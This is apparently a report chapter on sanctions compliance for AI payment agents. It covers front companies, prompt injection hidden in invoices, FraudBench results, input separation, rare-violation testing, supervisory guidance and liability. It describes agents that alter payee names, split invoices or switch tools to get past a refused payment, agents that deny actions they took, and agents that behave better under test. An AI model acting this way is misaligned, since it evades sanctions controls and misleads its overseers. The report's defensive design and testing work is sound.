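### Removing the name

A cross-border payment may pass through several banks, and each bank can screen only the details that reach it. If someone along the way deletes the payee's name or replaces it with a vague description, the later banks have no payee name to compare with the sanctions list, so lowering the match threshold does not help.

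Banks can hold any message in which a party's name is missing or is plainly a placeholder, such as "our client". This is a small burden on honest senders, who can supply the name. The check does not catch a message that looks complete but names the wrong company.

The wholesaler has evidence that its bank lacks, such as the contract and delivery records. The wholesaler's gate can check that the same company delivered the parts, issued the invoice and holds the bank account. A mismatch can be innocent, since some firms sell unpaid invoices to a finance company, which then collects the money. So the gate should hold a mismatched payment for a person to review instead of refusing it.

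### Front companies and the A7 network

A front company does business in its own name on behalf of someone else. It signs the contract, issues the invoice and holds the account, so the wholesaler's records all match.

On 1 October 2026, OFAC sanctioned the A7 Network, a payment system with ties to Russia, as a significant transnational criminal organisation. According to the US Treasury's release, *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), people already under US sanctions created and backed the network. It uses companies that the Treasury calls Sub-Agents to make payments linked to sanctioned people and industries look like ordinary trade. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that there are hundreds of these companies and that no Russian or other sanctioned customer appears in the payment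 chain.

Suppose a sanctioned Russian factory owes money to a machine maker in Germany. A front company in a third country pays the bill, so the German bank receives money from what looks like a normal trading firm. Every bank involved has screened real, correctly spelled company names, and none of the names is on a sanctions list. A front company can also receive the wholesaler's money on behalf of a sanctioned seller.

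The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) found that the Sub-Agents processed more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026, or nearly $1 billion a month. A7 claimed a total of $91.5 billion as of January 2026, about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade transactions in 2025. Both figures are uncertain because A7 had reason to exaggerate its business to attract customers, and FinCEN may not have found every Sub-Agent.

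OFAC had already listed several of the network's companies in August 2025. Five months later, A7 still claimed to process more than 2,000 transactions a day. If that is even roughly true, sanctions on the central companies did not stop the network. This is consistent with how screening works, since a list entry for A7 LLC does not help a bank recognise a Sub-Agent with an unrelated name.

Ownership checks may not help either, because the registered owner may be an acquaintance who holds the shares for a blocked person. A blocked person can also have an interest in the money itself, as Kerimov did in the GVA Capital case, which a share register would not show.

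FinCEN has proposed a rule that would prohibit transfers of funds in transactions involving the Sub-Agents, which Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7 a ‘significant transnational criminal organization’* (2026) describes as foreign shell companies. Shell companies are usually cheap to replace, so a gate that refuses payments to the ones investigators have named will miss a new one until someone identifies it. The Treasury keeps adding names. In another action under the same campaign, it sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key personnel (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*).

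The wholesaler's best defence is to investigate a supplier before the agent can pay it. A person can check that the company exists, sells this kind of product and delivered the goods. They should ask more questions if the company is only a few weeks old, has a bank account in a country unrelated to the trade, or takes over a contract just after the gate has refused the previous supplier. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so a gate that refused every such payment would turn away many honest small firms.

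These investigations are manageable if they cover only new suppliers and changed bank details. If the wholesaler pays 2,000 invoices a month and 40 of them involve a new supplier or a new account, checking those 40 at half an hour each takes 20 hours, and the other 1,960 payments go out without delay. An agent that buys from a different website every few minutes has no stable group of suppliers, and would be much less useful if a person had to approve each website.

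### Banks hidden in the payment route

Sanctions can also affect a payment because of a bank that neither the payer nor the payee chose. Foreign banks usually make dollar payments through accounts they hold at US banks, called correspondent accounts. In a notice issued on 5 October 2026, OFAC warned foreign banks that they risk sanctions if they continue to do business with Iran or its financial sector.

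If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank has knowingly taken part in certain sanctioned activities, it can impose strict conditions on the bank's US correspondent accounts or prohibit them. OFAC publishes a separate list, the CAPTA List, of banks whose accounts it prohibits. Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026) reports that the sanctions could come without notice.

PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) explains what this means for ordinary companies. Even if a supplier is not sanctioned and the payment is lawful, the route can become unusable because a bank several steps away has lost its correspondent account. This is PYMNTS's interpretation, as OFAC's explanation of the notice discusses the foreign banks but not companies' payment routes.

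An automated payer needs to distinguish an unusable route from a forbidden one. Losing a correspondent account may only make a payment fail, but sending money through an intermediary that is itself a blocked person can be a violation, as with the 403 payments that Bank of America made to or through blocked banks.

A gate that checks only the payee will catch neither problem. It should also check the identification codes of the banks on the route against both lists, which it can do by exact match. But the wholesaler often does not know the route, because its bank chooses the intermediaries after receiving the instruction. The wholesaler can ask the bank to screen the final route and to report why a payment failed.

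Whether the agent may try again depends on why the payment failed. Sending the money by a different route may be lawful if an intermediary has lost its US account, but it would be evasion if a bank stopped the payment because a blocked person was involved. An agent that receives only the message "payment failed" cannot distinguish the two cases, so a person should find out the reason before the agent does anything else.

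### Instructions hidden in an invoice

In a prompt injection, an attacker types an instruction directly into a conversation or hides it in a document that the agent will read later. For example, an attacker might write in an invoice that the supplier's bank details have changed, or that the compliance department has already approved the payment. The model reads this text alongside the wholesaler's own instructions and may fail to recognize that the two carry different authority.

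This danger exists even if the agent reliably obeys its employer. In most of the rule-breaking tests described earlier, the agent knew the rule and broke it under ordinary pressure, but a deceived agent may believe it is following the rule. The wholesaler would still be strictly liable for the payment, although regulators might treat a company that was tricked more leniently than one that was careless.

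Researchers have measured the problem for several years. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether agents resisted injected instructions and whether they still completed their normal tasks. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) makes the agent a simulated bank assistant and adds a caller who lies. Pai and Xian wrote 150 attacks and reported results for 107. Of those, 90 cover ten kinds of fraud, with nine attacks each, and the other 17 are longer attacks in several steps.

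The simulated bank has 125 fictional customers, 126 accounts and 698 internal policy documents. The agent has 17 tools for tasks such as verifying identities, changing contact details and transferring money. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the dishonest caller. Pai and Xian did not use the most heavily safety-trained models for this role, because those models often refused to play a fraudster and would have made the bank look safer than it was. They also removed clues such as account names containing the word "mule".

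Many of the attacks depend on a single fact. In one, the caller requests a cash withdrawal limit only $10 above the maximum. In others, something the caller did earlier makes a normally acceptable request unsafe. For example, a caller may ask to move money between two accounts with the same owner after admitting that the money is another company's payroll.

The table shows how many attacks each agent handled safely.

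| Agent | Prompt injection, of 9 | Money mules, of 9 | Multi-step attacks, of 17 | All attacks, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8 | 1 | 9 | 69 (64.5%) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra 550B | 7 | 2 | 8 | 62 (57.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6 | 1 | 4 | 57 (53.3%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 | 1 | 4 | 53 (49.5%) |

Together, the four agents failed nine of 36 injection tests and 31 of 36 money-mule tests. The money-mule tests include requests to move money for third parties and to split it into smaller amounts, so they are the closest in the benchmark to the A7 network's methods. An agent that notices a suspicious instruction in a document may therefore still miss a suspicious business arrangement.

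To pass a scenario in this benchmark, the agent had to meet every requirement, which could include recognising the warning sign, keeping customer details private and giving the right reason when it handed a case to a person. An agent that refused a transfer but revealed a phone number would fail, so a failure does not always mean that money moved.

Pai and Xian used GPT-5.4 Nano to judge the transcripts and had not yet checked the tool calls with a program. The judge could therefore also have made the opposite error, passing an agent that sounded cautious but had carried out the transfer.

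The results are also preliminary. Each agent faced each attack once, and with only nine injection tests, a score of eight is compatible with a true success rate from about 52 to nearly 100 percent. None of the four agents in the table is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may resist injection better. The benchmark has no matching set of honest customers yet, so it does not measure how many legitimate requests a cautious agent would refuse.

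Gemini 3.6 Flash also did worse when it had to find the right policy itself. It scored 64.5 percent in the main test, where the search tool returned the documents it needed, and 51.0 percent when it had to search all 698 documents.

Attacks succeeded more often in the NOMOS and FinHarness tests described earlier. Without those defences, the success rates were 46.5 and 38.3 percent respectively. The models, attacks and definitions of success differ, so these numbers do not show a trend. But even a 1 percent success rate would be dangerous if a dishonest supplier could keep sending new invoices, because 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

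### Keeping untrusted text out of payment fields

Models still fall for some injections, so the wholesaler can reduce how much untrusted text reaches the model that controls payments. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system that does this when checking the identities of credit applicants. The decision-making model never receives the applicants' raw documents, because a separate step extracts the required fields, removes unnecessary personal information and passes on the rest.

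For invoices, ordinary code can then check that the amount is a number, the due date is a valid date, and the supplier number has the right length. None of these fields has room for a sentence telling the agent to ignore its instructions. The code can discard any extra text or send it to a person.

Fields that contain ordinary language remain a weakness because a company name or a description of the goods could contain an instruction. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a specially written value in an extracted field can still reach the model. Instead of passing on the extracted name, the wholesaler's code can look up the supplier number and take the name from the wholesaler's own records. It could also replace the description with a category from a fixed list, such as "machine parts".

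Separation can fail in a way that is harder to notice if the extraction step uses a language model. A deceptive invoice might make that model copy the wrong supplier number or amount. Each value would have the right format, so it would pass the field checks. To catch these errors, the gate has to compare the values with an independent record, such as the purchase order the wholesaler created before the invoice arrived.

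The drawback is that the agent loses information an honest supplier put in the free text. A note might explain that one part was missing from the delivery and the wholesaler should pay only half the amount. Without the note, the agent would overpay or, if the amounts disagree, hold the invoice.

Guda and colleagues report that their system settled about four in five cases automatically on the same day, while manual processing had taken several days. This suggests that an agent can remain useful without seeing raw documents. But that figure is for the whole system, and they did not measure how many more cases it could have settled with the full text or how many attacks the extraction step stopped.

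### Feeding the gate false information

If the gate gets its facts from the model, an attacker who deceives the model also deceives the gate. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research papers, technical standards and incident reports on agents that handle money. They identified 12 ways a failure in one part of a payment system can bypass another part's defences and cause harm there, though they consider a few speculative.

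False information can do less damage when the gate's check is exact. Suppose a deceived agent tries to pay a cryptocurrency wallet on OFAC's list. The gate compares the address with the list and blocks the payment, whether or not anyone has detected the deception. If the agent changes one character to avoid the match, the money can no longer reach the listed wallet, because the address also determines where it goes.

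Banks usually route payments by account number, so the agent can change the payee's name without changing who receives the money. A gate with a threshold of 85 would hold a payment to "Mellat Insurance Company" but could miss one to "Mellat Ins. Co.", even though both would go to the same insurer's account.

Suppose an injected instruction deceives the agent in 25 percent of cases, and a fuzzy gate misses 2 percent of altered names. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden payment goes through in 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.5 percent of cases. An exact check on a correct record would reduce the gate's miss rate to zero, and therefore the combined rate too. With the fuzzy gate, the combined rate could be much higher than 0.5 percent, because the failures may not be independent when the attacker who writes the deceptive instruction can also choose the altered name.

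The gate can prevent this by looking up the payee's details in verified records, as the pseudocode gate does. It then always screens the name that a person verified, however the supplier spells it on the invoice. A deceived agent could still choose the wrong supplier, but only one that someone has already approved and that the gate will screen again.

A supplier that controls none of the company's internal records would then have to deceive whoever maintains them. When a request to change a supplier's bank details arrives, an employee should therefore confirm it by calling the supplier on a number already in the records, because the request may also contain a false phone number.

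In some countries, banks compare the payee's name with the account holder's and warn the payer if they differ. This check can also catch a name altered to evade sanctions screening, because the more it differs from the sanctions entry, the more it usually differs from the name on the account. An agent must not be able to dismiss the warning itself. The check doesn't catch a front company, because its name matches its account.

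Verified records cost little when the wholesaler pays the same suppliers every month. They are less practical for an agent that uses x402 to buy data from websites it has never visited, where it may know only the wallet address. The agent could still check for an exact match against listed addresses, but a sanctioned seller can create a new address for free. A company could limit the agent to approved websites, which would make it safer but prevent it from finding a cheaper seller on its own.

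### Twenty tries at one payment

An agent can find a way past a gate even when it is not under attack. If the gate blocks a payment to "Mellat Insurance Company" and returns an error, the agent may treat the error as a formatting problem and try a shorter name, split the invoice into two payments or use a different payment tool. These are sensible responses to many software errors, but after a sanctions refusal each one is an attempt to evade the rule, whatever the agent's reason.

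Lee and colleagues' office tests make this behaviour plausible, though they did not test altered payments. Their agents broke more rules when instructed to keep going until the task was complete.

If each altered request has a probability p of passing, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a gate stops 98 percent of individual attempts, an agent that can try twenty times has about a one-in-three chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33).

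| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

To keep the total risk at 2 percent over twenty attempts, the gate could let through only about one altered request in 1,000. Few name-matching systems could achieve that, so reducing the number of attempts is easier.

The attempts will not be independent. A fixed gate returns the same result for the same request and data, so repeating a refused request unchanged achieves nothing. Trying twenty spellings also achieves nothing if the gate screens a verified name that the agent cannot alter. But an agent that learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. For example, if the error message includes a match score of 91, the agent can see whether its next version brings the score closer to 85.

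The gate should therefore give the agent very little information about a sanctions refusal. It can return a case number and an instruction not to resubmit, and send the matching name and score only to the compliance officer. For an invalid date or a missing invoice number, it can return full details of the error so the agent can correct it.

### Making a refusal last

The gate has to limit attempts by invoice and supplier, across every agent and session. If it instead allowed two attempts for each agent, and the wholesaler ran ten agents, they could make twenty attempts at the same invoice. The gate also has to keep the count itself, because an agent could start a new session with no record of the earlier refusal.

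The limit can depend on the cause of the failure. After a technical error, the agent might have three attempts, if a person or program has confirmed that the earlier ones sent no money. After a sanctions refusal, it should not retry until a person has reviewed the case. This rarely delays ordinary work. If 20 of the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly payments fail because of mistyped data, the agent can still correct them itself.

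The refusal should also cover the underlying party, not just the name in the request. When the gate refuses a payment, it can record the supplier's registration number, bank account, address and unpaid invoices, then hold any new request that shares any of these. If the blocked parts dealer's $8,400 invoice reappears under another company's name, the purchase order will connect it to the refused payment.

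If the gate could link every altered request to the right party, it would treat all twenty attempts as one decision, and the chance of a wrong payment would stay at 2 percent. In practice the links will be incomplete, because a well-prepared front company can have its own address, account and invoice. The method works best against an improvising agent, which cannot set up a new company within seconds.

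The FraudBench results are a reason to store this information outside the model. In the multi-step attacks, an earlier admission or failed attempt should have changed how the agent treated a later request. The four agents handled only 25 of 68 such cases safely. A gate that records a refusal in a database does not depend on the model to recall the refusal or interpret it correctly.

The records must also be easy to group by case. Guda and colleagues found during an internal audit that their system had logged its agents' tool calls, but nobody could tell which case each call belonged to. If the wholesaler's system had the same fault, the wholesaler could have a complete record of twenty refused requests and not realise that they all concerned one invoice.

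Stopping the first attempt before it reaches the bank also protects the wholesaler's money. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bank that receives a customer's order to wire money to a blocked person should freeze the money. The agent cannot send the frozen money again, but it could retry with the remaining balance. If the bank caught twenty attempts to pay one $8,400 invoice, it might freeze $168,000.

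Some systems let an agent check a name without requesting a payment. This helps find problems early, but it also lets the agent try different spellings until one passes. These checks should therefore count toward the retry limit, and the gate should screen the verified name again when the agent requests the payment.

A lasting refusal can repeat a false positive, just as a suppression rule can repeat a wrong clearance, so a supplier that merely shares a name with a listed company could have every invoice held. The wholesaler needs a quick way to correct this. A compliance officer who finds that the supplier is a different company can release it, record the evidence and set a date for another review. The agent can then pay the supplier's later invoices, subject to the usual checks, but it must not be able to create or change the release itself.

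## Testing for very rare violations

Even with a gate, verified supplier records and refusals that last, the wholesaler doesn't know how often a forbidden payment would still get through. Counting failures on test cases works well if the failure rate is 10 percent. But sanctions law allows no violations, and a perfect score on a few hundred cases is weak evidence that a system will almost never commit one.

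### What a clean test proves

In Huyut's simulated bank, the agents in three of the five harnesses made no mistakes in roughly 57 sanctions cases each. An agent that failed one case in thirty would still have about a 14 percent chance of a perfect score on a test of that size.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

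(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system commits no violations in n test cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. A clean run of 57 cases gives a bound of about 5 percent, and a clean run of 300 gives 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean cases. A system with a rate above the bound would pass such a test less than 5 percent of the time, but this doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the bound.

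| Failures in the test | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, because a tester who keeps extending the test until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems. If engineers repair the fault behind a failure, the count restarts from zero, since the repaired system is a new one.

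Only a payment that the rule forbids counts as a trial. Paying an innocent supplier correctly doesn't show what the agent would do with a blocked one. The invented bank makes a million payments a month, and only ten of them involve a listed party. At that rate, it would take 25,000 years to collect three million trials from real payments.

The low base rate also makes some targets easier to reach. If one payment in 100,000 would go to a blocked party and the system lets 10 percent of those through, only one payment in a million is a violation. About 30 clean trials are enough to show a miss rate below 10 percent. At a 10 percent miss rate, the wholesaler, which makes 24,000 payments a year, would commit about one violation every 42 years. The invented bank would still commit one a month. It would need about 3,600 clean trials to show that it would expect no more than one violation in ten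 years.

This shortcut depends on the base rate staying low. The rate could rise, because a blocked supplier that gets past the block will send more invoices. It also can't be fully measured, because nobody can count the front companies that investigators haven't identified.

### Why the bound does not last

Writing three million different, realistic cases and knowing the right answer to each is much harder than running the trials. At five seconds per trial, a hundred machines could finish them in less than two days.

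Running 300 test names 10,000 times each would not solve this problem, because if the agent always treats a given name the same way, those three million runs provide only as much evidence as 300 trials. Repetition does help when an agent may respond differently to the same task. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, recommend repeated runs for this reason, but leave open how many a high-stakes agent needs.

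The bound also applies only to the system that the company tested. A new model version, an extra sentence in the instructions or another tool can change how the agent behaves. If the developer replaced the model every two months, the wholesaler would have to run 50,000 trials a day to keep renewing a one-in-a-million claim. Changes to the sanctions list matter too, because a test of mostly Spanish names provides little evidence of how the agent will handle a batch of Chinese names that OFAC adds later. Test results for a fixed gate stay valid longer, since replacing the model doesn't change the gate's code.

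Attackers weaken the rule of three's bound most, because the rule assumes that future cases resemble randomly sampled test cases, and a dishonest supplier chooses its case deliberately. If one spelling in a million gets past the gate, a supplier that discovers it can put it on every invoice.

An agent might also behave better when it recognises a test. Hsu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for benchmarks. The wholesaler can at least avoid obvious clues, such as test suppliers that all share one address or all invoice for round amounts.

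### When two checks fail together

Adding a second check looks like a cheap way to reach a very low failure rate. If two checks each miss 1 percent of forbidden payments and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent. The company could support this figure with 300 clean trials of each check, whereas testing the combined system directly would take 30,000. (Both upper bounds would hold together with about 90 percent confidence instead of 95.)

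Separate tests cannot show that the errors are independent, however. In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first has missed)

| Share of the first check's misses that the second repeats | Both miss | Forbidden payments made per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 95% | 0.95% | 9,500 |

A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent can easily repeat its errors, as probably happened with the 14-day withdrawal limit in Huyut's bank. An agent that starts counting a day late will accept a withdrawal the day after the deadline, and a reviewer that counts the same way will approve it. If each independently miscounted 30 percent of cases, 9 percent would get past both, but if the reviewer always repeated the agent's count, all 30 percent would. A date function in ordinary code would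 not share the error.

Checks can also share data. If the wholesaler's gate and its bank buy their sanctions lists from the same supplier, neither will catch a sanctioned party that the supplier has left out. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to consider common assumptions, data and methods that could affect several models at once.

To measure the overlap, a tester can run the first check's misses through the second. Suppose the first check misses 20 of 2,000 planted names and the second has an overall miss rate of 1 percent. If their misses were independent, the second check would miss an average of 0.2 of those 20. If it misses 12, the two checks together miss 0.6 percent of the planted names, sixty times the rate expected under independence.

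### Building evidence from planted and past payments

The wholesaler can test the agent with forbidden payments it creates itself. It invents a company, adds the name to its private copy of the sanctions list, and sends the agent an invoice under a slightly altered name. The invoice lists an account the wholesaler owns, so a failed test only moves money between its own accounts. If the system stopped ten such invoices a week for a year and didn't change during that time, the upper bound on its failure rate for these tests would be about 0.6 percent. Pairing each invoice with a similar but legitimate one would also measure over-refusal.

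A program can check whether OFAC's real updates have arrived, which a test with an invented name can't show. It picks a few of the day's new entries from OFAC's published list and checks whether the gate would pay them, using a test mode that cannot send money. Running this check daily could have caught the 2023 supplier error at Bank of America.

Human reviewers also need to be tested with planted cases. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but wrong action to approve, intercepting it before it takes effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would also track approval times and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the logs show that reviewers approve nearly everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

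A company can sometimes test an exact rule on every possible input, which leaves no statistical uncertainty about those inputs. The NOMOS gates take 3 microseconds per decision. At that speed, a program could check every amount up to $50,000, cent by cent, in 15 seconds, and every combination of two owners' shares, in hundredths of a percent, in about two and a half minutes. Checking three owners' shares would take nearly six days, so a solver that analyzes all the values at once becomes more practical.

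Someone other than the gate's programmer should write the expected answers. A programmer who remembers OFAC's ownership threshold as "more than 50 percent" instead of "50 percent or more" could put the same mistake in both the gate and its test, and the test would pass.

Before changing its model or gate, the wholesaler can replay last year's payments through the new version and examine every decision that differs. This mainly reveals over-refusals, since few past payments will have involved a blocked person. An agent is harder to replay than a gate because it may make a new tool call, for which the records contain no reply. The wholesaler therefore needs simulated tools that can answer new requests. It also needs the sanctions list as it stood on each payment's date.

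A lookback instead checks payments against today's information. When OFAC lists a company, the wholesaler searches its past and scheduled payments for that company's names, accounts and owners. Payments made before the listing were usually lawful, but any made between the listing and the gate's next update may be violations. New ownership records can also show that a supplier was already blocked months ago. These searches find some of the real misses that can't be reproduced with planted names, but only after someone has uncovered the missing fact.

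All these tests should score the actions the systems executed, because an agent may deny an action it has just taken, as Huyut's agents sometimes did. The tester should also count the forbidden payments the agent requested and the gate stopped. If the agent requests eight of 100 forbidden payments and the gate stops all eight, no money has gone to a blocked person, but the gate alone prevented those eight violations.

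### Tests that a solver has checked

Writing thousands of good test cases by hand is slow, and a mistake in the marking can make a faulty agent look safe. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a written manual and a list of tools into test cases and checks them for consistency.

A language model first writes a scenario from part of the manual, such as a request for a computer monitor that is already in the warehouse. It then writes two descriptions of correct behaviour. One is a list of checks on the agent's tool calls, for example that the agent must never create a purchase order for this monitor. The other is a world model, which records what must be true before each tool may run and what running it changes. The language model writes the two descriptions separately, so that a mistake in one may show up as a disagreement with the other.

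The solver Z3 looks for such disagreements. It first searches for a sequence of tool calls that passes every check but violates the world model. For example, a manual might tell staff to screen a payee before paying, while the checks require both steps but not their order. Z3 would find the sequence "pay, then screen", exposing the missing check. It then searches for sequences that the world model allows but exactly one check rejects, because that check may be too strict. A language model proposes repairs for up to five rounds, and people can review any unresolved cases.

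Anand and colleagues obtained 285 finished cases from 703 drafts. The cases covered six domains, including airline customer service and cabin safety but not banking. Six models attempted each case five times, and none achieved very high compliance. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76 percent involved a missing tool call. A payment agent that never called the screening tool would fail in this way, even if the payee turned out to be innocent.

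The same language model, GPT-5.4, wrote both descriptions, so it could have misread the manual the same way both times. Anand and colleagues inspected the nearly 300 cases that had passed automatically and found no such shared mistake. By the rule of three, the rate of shared mistakes is therefore below about 1 percent, assuming the inspectors would have noticed them. That bound is low enough for comparing agents, but far too high to certify a one-in-a-million failure rate.

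The solver also searched only sequences of up to 16 tool calls, because longer ones took much more time. It could therefore miss a flaw in the checks that appears only when an agent retries a payment for the twentieth time.

### What banking supervisors expect

The model guidance that three US regulators issued in April 2026, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, does not cover most of the system described here. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which rules out the agent. It also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which rules out a fixed action gate. A name matcher that learned its weights from data would probably still count as a model.

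Banks still have to manage the excluded parts. Under the guidance, they should choose suitable controls through their own risk management. A bank can face supervisory action if poor model management leads to a violation of law. The guidance's principles are also useful for testing agents. They include validating a system before its first use, comparing its output with real outcomes, and having independent experts challenge it.

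Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues accept that the exclusion gives banks flexibility but argue that it leaves supervisors' expectations unclear. An article in American Banker similarly objects that it leaves bankers to work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the regulators promised to request information on the subject "in the near future".

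In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the OCC's term for what other regulators call AI. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. For example, the OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

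Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is the right distinction for sanctions, but the firm adds that the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks.

The UK's approach covers more technology but fewer firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its *SS1/23* (2023) applies to models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology". Its five principles include independent validation, and it specifically mentions the risks of AI, so it seems to cover a language model that chooses payments. But it applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which excludes many smaller banks.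 Under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a firm that receives this permission for the first time has 12 months to comply with *SS1/23*.

The wholesaler is not a bank, so neither document applies to it. Its bank may ask how it tests the agent, but different banks could ask for different evidence.

### Reliability profiles

Hsu and colleagues have drafted a proposal for an Agent Reliability Profile, which would give companies, banks and regulators a common form for that evidence. The profile would cover a whole deployment, including the model, harness, tools and login credentials. This makes sense because Huyut's tests showed that the same model can break rules more or less often depending on its harness.

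A profile is a claim about an agent that a test could disprove. It covers how much the agent does without human approval, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. The wholesaler might claim that its agent reliably pays approved suppliers up to $50,000 a day through the gate and cannot edit supplier records. The profile also includes floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however well it performs on average.

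There are three levels of evidence. At Level 1 the company describes the system from its documents and settings, at Level 2 the company tests the system, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The claim as a whole gets the lowest level of any of its parts. If an assessor verified the gate but the wholesaler had only documents describing where the agent works, the whole profile would be Level 1.

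Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, and that the first two levels rely on self-assessment. Tests may also differ from real operations, and an agent can change between tests. Hsu and colleagues have not yet shown that profiles of real deployments predict incidents. One of their two worked examples is an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, and its claim explicitly excludes sanctions evasion.

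The floors are also hard to verify by testing when a rule is near-absolute. If a system meets a floor such as "no attempted prohibited action" in all 100 test cases, that shows only that its failure rate is probably below 3 percent. Having an independent assessor run the same 100 cases could make the result more trustworthy, but it would not lower that bound. In the worked examples, a profile lasts one month, or less if the system changes materially. Supporting a one-in-a-million claim would therefore require three million new trials every month, unless some of the old evidence still applied.

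The wholesaler could make its profile more informative by stating the number of trials beside each floor. For example, it could report that the system made no payment in 3,000 planted attempts, which puts the failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. It would also need to list the kinds of altered name it tested and the model version it used. A bank reading the profile would then know that the figure doesn't cover front companies or later versions of the model.

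## Who is liable when an agent makes a forbidden payment

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays $500 in stablecoin for a file of technical drawings, and the seller's wallet turns out to belong to a blocked person. OFAC can't fine the agent, which is software with no money or legal standing of its own. The wholesaler deployed the agent, but three other businesses may have helped move the money: the agent's wallet provider, the stablecoin's issuer, and the operator of the payment protocol (the shared software that carries out the transfer).

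### Control, knowledge and benefit

The wholesaler is a US company, so it is strictly liable under existing law. The extent of the others' liability is less certain. No authority seems to have acted yet on a payment that a language-model agent chose. In July 2026, Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, were still urging companies to build controls before the first such case.

They predict that authorities will look at who controlled the payment, who knew about it and who benefited. Control includes funding the wallet, setting the agent's permissions, signing the transfer and having the power to stop it. Knowledge includes what a party could have found out. A US payer is liable regardless of these tests, so the tests mainly indicate whom OFAC would pursue and how severely.

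| Possible defendant | Control | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler (deployer) | Funds the wallet and sets the agent's limits | Can investigate the seller | Receives the file |
| Wallet provider | High if it holds the keys or signs payments | Can check wallet addresses and users' locations | May earn fees |
| Stablecoin issuer | Can often freeze tokens | Sees addresses but rarely knows who owns them | Earns income on its reserves |
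| Protocol operator | High if it can stop transfers, low if nobody can change the code | Can see public transaction records | May earn fees |

Enzer and colleagues expect the deployer to be the first to face liability. But one company's liability doesn't excuse another company, as OFSI showed when it fined both Apple's subsidiary and Deutsche Bank.

The closest precedent for a wallet provider is Exodus, a US company whose software lets people hold cryptocurrency and trade it through outside exchanges. Exodus did not process the trades, but according to DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026), it agreed to pay OFAC $3.1 million for 254 occasions on which it supported users who had said they were in Iran. OFAC treated the wallet as a service exported to Iran, so a provider can be liable without handling any money. But these users had told Exodus where they were,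 so the case is weak evidence that a provider would be liable for failing to notice who owns a stranger's wallet.

Incorporating abroad may not prevent liability either. ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange incorporated in Switzerland, settled with OFAC for $750,000 in 2025. OFAC applied US law because the company's headquarters, leaders and most of its relevant staff, including the engineers who wrote its code, were in Denver.

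Enzer and colleagues think protocol operators face the most risk where someone can stop a transaction, and less where nobody can change the code. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). It ruled that OFAC could not block certain unchangeable programs of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, because they were not property that anyone could own. The court did not decide whether an operator is liable for a user's payment.

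Individuals can also be liable. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counts three actions against individuals among OFAC's 14 enforcement actions that year, though all three involved sanctioned Russian oligarchs or their property. The wholesaler can require its wallet provider by contract to reimburse it for a fine, but OFAC could still fine the wholesaler.

### Software as an "electronic agent"

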